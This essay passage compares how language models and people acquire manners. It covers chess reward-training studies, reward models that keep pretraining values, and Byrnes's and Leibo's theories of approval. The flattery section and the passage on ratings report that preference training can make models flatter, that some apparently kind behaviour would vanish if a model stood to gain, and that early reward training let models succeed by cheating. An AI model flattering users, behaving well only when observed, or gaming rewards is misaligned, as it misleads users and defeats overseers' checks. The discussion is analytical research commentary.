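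Shen and colleagues chose chess because they could control everything the models had learned. They pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles. Reward training reliably improved the models' first attempts. When the models had 16 attempts per puzzle, reward training hardly helped the larger ones and made some slightly worse.

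On easy puzzles, rewards strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, they sometimes strengthened correct moves that the model had almost never made, but they also strengthened some wrong moves. So rewards can do more than reinforce a model's usual habits. If a reward raises a move's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, it adds about 10 bits, more than both kinds of reward add in Byrnes's example.

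How well language models perform after reward training still depends on pretraining. Models that predicted human games better before reward training solved more puzzles after it, and Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model they trained on mathematical text. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports a similar result for programming.

A reward can't strengthen an action the learner never tries. Shen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned from self-play alone, but that this isn't yet practical for language, because a model starting from nothing would almost never write anything worth rewarding. A newcomer who has never bowed has the same problem. Watching other guests bow can make the newcomer likely enough to try it, whatever then decides whether they keep bowing.

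### Love or freedom

Rewards for preferred answers are meant to reflect what people prefer, but the reward model that predicts those preferences has usually already learned a culture in pretraining, because developers build it from a language model. Christian and colleagues tested whether the reward model keeps values from pretraining.

In one study, researchers asked ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. The models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In earlier work, one developer had trained two reward models on the same preferences, and the top answer was a variation of "Love" for the one based on Gemma and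 "Freedom" for the one based on Llama.

The same difference appeared in the pretrained language models, before any reward training. Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from both families on identical preferences. The gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with more data, removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many comparisons.

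One-word answers are a crude measure of values, and the experiments that varied the training data used small models. Even so, predictive learning partly shapes the reward used in post-training. A model trained on this reward will learn some of what the raters prefer and some of what the reward model absorbed from text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that pretraining was the main source of models' biases in reasoning and decision-making. That makes it more plausible that ChatGPT's preference for gossip and bad news also came from text, although nobody tested those biases in the same way.

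### What to say about a bad cake

A friend who has baked a terrible cake asks what you thought of it. Psychologists have modelled the choice of reply as a compromise between wanting to inform the friend, make them feel good, and give a certain impression of yourself. People who want to be both honest and kind often choose something indirect, such as "not amazing".

In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used this theory to track how such compromises change during preference training. They made eight versions by combining two language models, two sets of preferences and two training methods, and gave each version the same social situations at regular points in training.

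The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. The choice of preferences mattered, but initial differences between models persisted. Qwen, for example, kept giving more weight to information than Llama did. This fits the results on reward models, but Qwen and Llama had already been through their makers' post-training, so the lasting differences may not all come from pretraining.

### Flattery and the wish for approval

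Preference training can teach a model to flatter often, even if raters prefer flattery only slightly. Suppose they choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. By the rule for reward models, the flattering answer scores about 0.4 points higher. If b is 5 and the model flattered in 20% of its answers before training, it will flatter in about 65% afterwards.

Murthy and colleagues' results give this some indirect support. Models trained on human raters' preferences put more weight on the listener's feelings than models trained on preferences generated by another AI system. But the two sets of preferences were also meant to encourage different qualities, so the difference may not come from the use of human raters.

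Flattery can also appear without new rewards. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback, the models answered as expected of a speaker who wants to seem kind but cares little about informing or actually pleasing the listener. The researchers had predicted this pattern for flattery. Since the instruction alone produced it, a flattering answer doesn't show that its writer, human or machine, is pursuing approval.

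Training on ratings resembles Byrnes's Approval Reward in some ways. In both, the learner finds out from other people's reactions what pleases them, and then does more of it. Both also work when nobody is there to react, because a reward model can replace absent raters and a person can imagine a friend's reaction.

The main difference is how approval becomes a reward. A rater's judgement changes the model only because engineers wrote a program that turns judgements into parameter updates, whereas the reward signal Byrnes describes arises inside the person and depends on who gives the compliment. An ordinary reward model pools its raters' choices and scores an answer the same regardless of who liked it.

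Developers usually stop updating a model's parameters when they release it, so the model can go on flattering people for years without any reward. It keeps the habit because it has stopped learning, whereas a person who no longer gets anything out of flattery can still learn to give it up. The model's behavior is therefore not evidence that people would keep following a norm after all rewards for it had stopped.

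Byrnes also points out that ratings can't separate two kinds of good behaviour that look the same to the rater. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 typical responses come from reliable kindness, 5 come from kindness that would vanish if the model had something to gain, and 35 are rude. If ratings remove all the rude responses, about 92% of the rest come from reliable kindness and 8% don't, the same 12 to 1 ratio as before. Byrnes worries more about rewards for correct answers, because they favour whatever succeeds. In some early versions of this training, a model could succeed by cheating. Parents face a similar problem with a child who is good only while they are watching, though a child may also have some inborn concern for others.

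### What models can show about people

Pretrained language models settle one point in the prediction theorists' favour by showing that a learner can pick up manners in text by prediction alone. This was reasonable to doubt before such models existed, since the right thing to do depends on so many details. The models produce different greetings for Tokyo and Texas without ever receiving a reward for either. So when people adapt their manners smoothly to a new setting, that skill is not in itself evidence of a social reward.

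We would need more evidence to conclude that people learn manners in the same way. AlphaZero became a very strong chess player without studying any human games, but human champions do study other people's games. A machine's success can show that one method is enough for a task, but other methods may also be enough, and a brain could use any of them.

The text also came from people who already had whatever rewards people have. In pretraining, Shen and colleagues' chess models only predicted moves and received no reward for winning. But the people who had played those games were mostly trying to win, so the models' moves tended to serve that goal too. The simulated shoppers who bought status goods may have picked up approval-seeking from human text in the same way. A cleaner test would need a large body of writing by people without social rewards, which does not exist.

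The data also differ in amount and form. Hillier and colleagues estimate that an average 12-year-old has encountered 100 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion, about 148,000 times as many. Learning manners by prediction might require far more examples than any child gets. But a child learns from more than text, and so may learn more from each example. Text also states many things that a guest at a reception has to work out, such as why somebody bowed.

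The same problem weakens the argument from models in favour of reward. Developers needed rewards to make chatbots reliably helpful and polite, but this doesn't show that people need rewards to become polite. A pretrained model has learned to continue everybody's text, so something has to settle which sort of writer it will imitate. The newcomer has one body, one past and one place in the queue, which may already settle much of whom they will imitate.

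### The comparison according to Leibo and according to Byrnes

Leibo and colleagues judge their theory by its usefulness, so they can accept that success in a machine proves nothing about neurons. They can also answer the point about who wrote the text, because their theory starts with adults who have already absorbed what people in their culture enjoy and pursue. Because it starts with adults, the theory can't explain how an infant comes to care about anyone's approval.

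Post-training fits Leibo and colleagues' theory fairly well. A rating makes an answer more or less likely, as a sanction does in their account. The evidence that preference training adjusts existing values without replacing them also fits, because in their theory disapproval changes a pattern people have already learned. But in models, engineers supply the step from prediction to output. To extend the comparison to people, Leibo and colleagues need evidence that a person's predictions lead to action without some further motive.

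Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion from language models. He argues that people can't turn predictions directly into actions. If he is right, the success of language models is weak evidence about human motives. The finger-lifting experiments are some evidence against his premise.

Byrnes adds a thought experiment about how culture grows, in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a comparable position invented writing, science and industry, which he credits to reward learning and planning. He doubts that language models as we know them could do the same. He thinks a model that had read the diaries of 1,000 people learning a branch of mathematics would pick up the subject and the usual misconceptions, but not a general ability to learn new subjects as those people did. A reader objected that inventing things is also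 human behaviour, so a good enough imitator would invent things too. Nobody has run the experiment. Even if people invent customs through reward learning, they could still pass them on through prediction.
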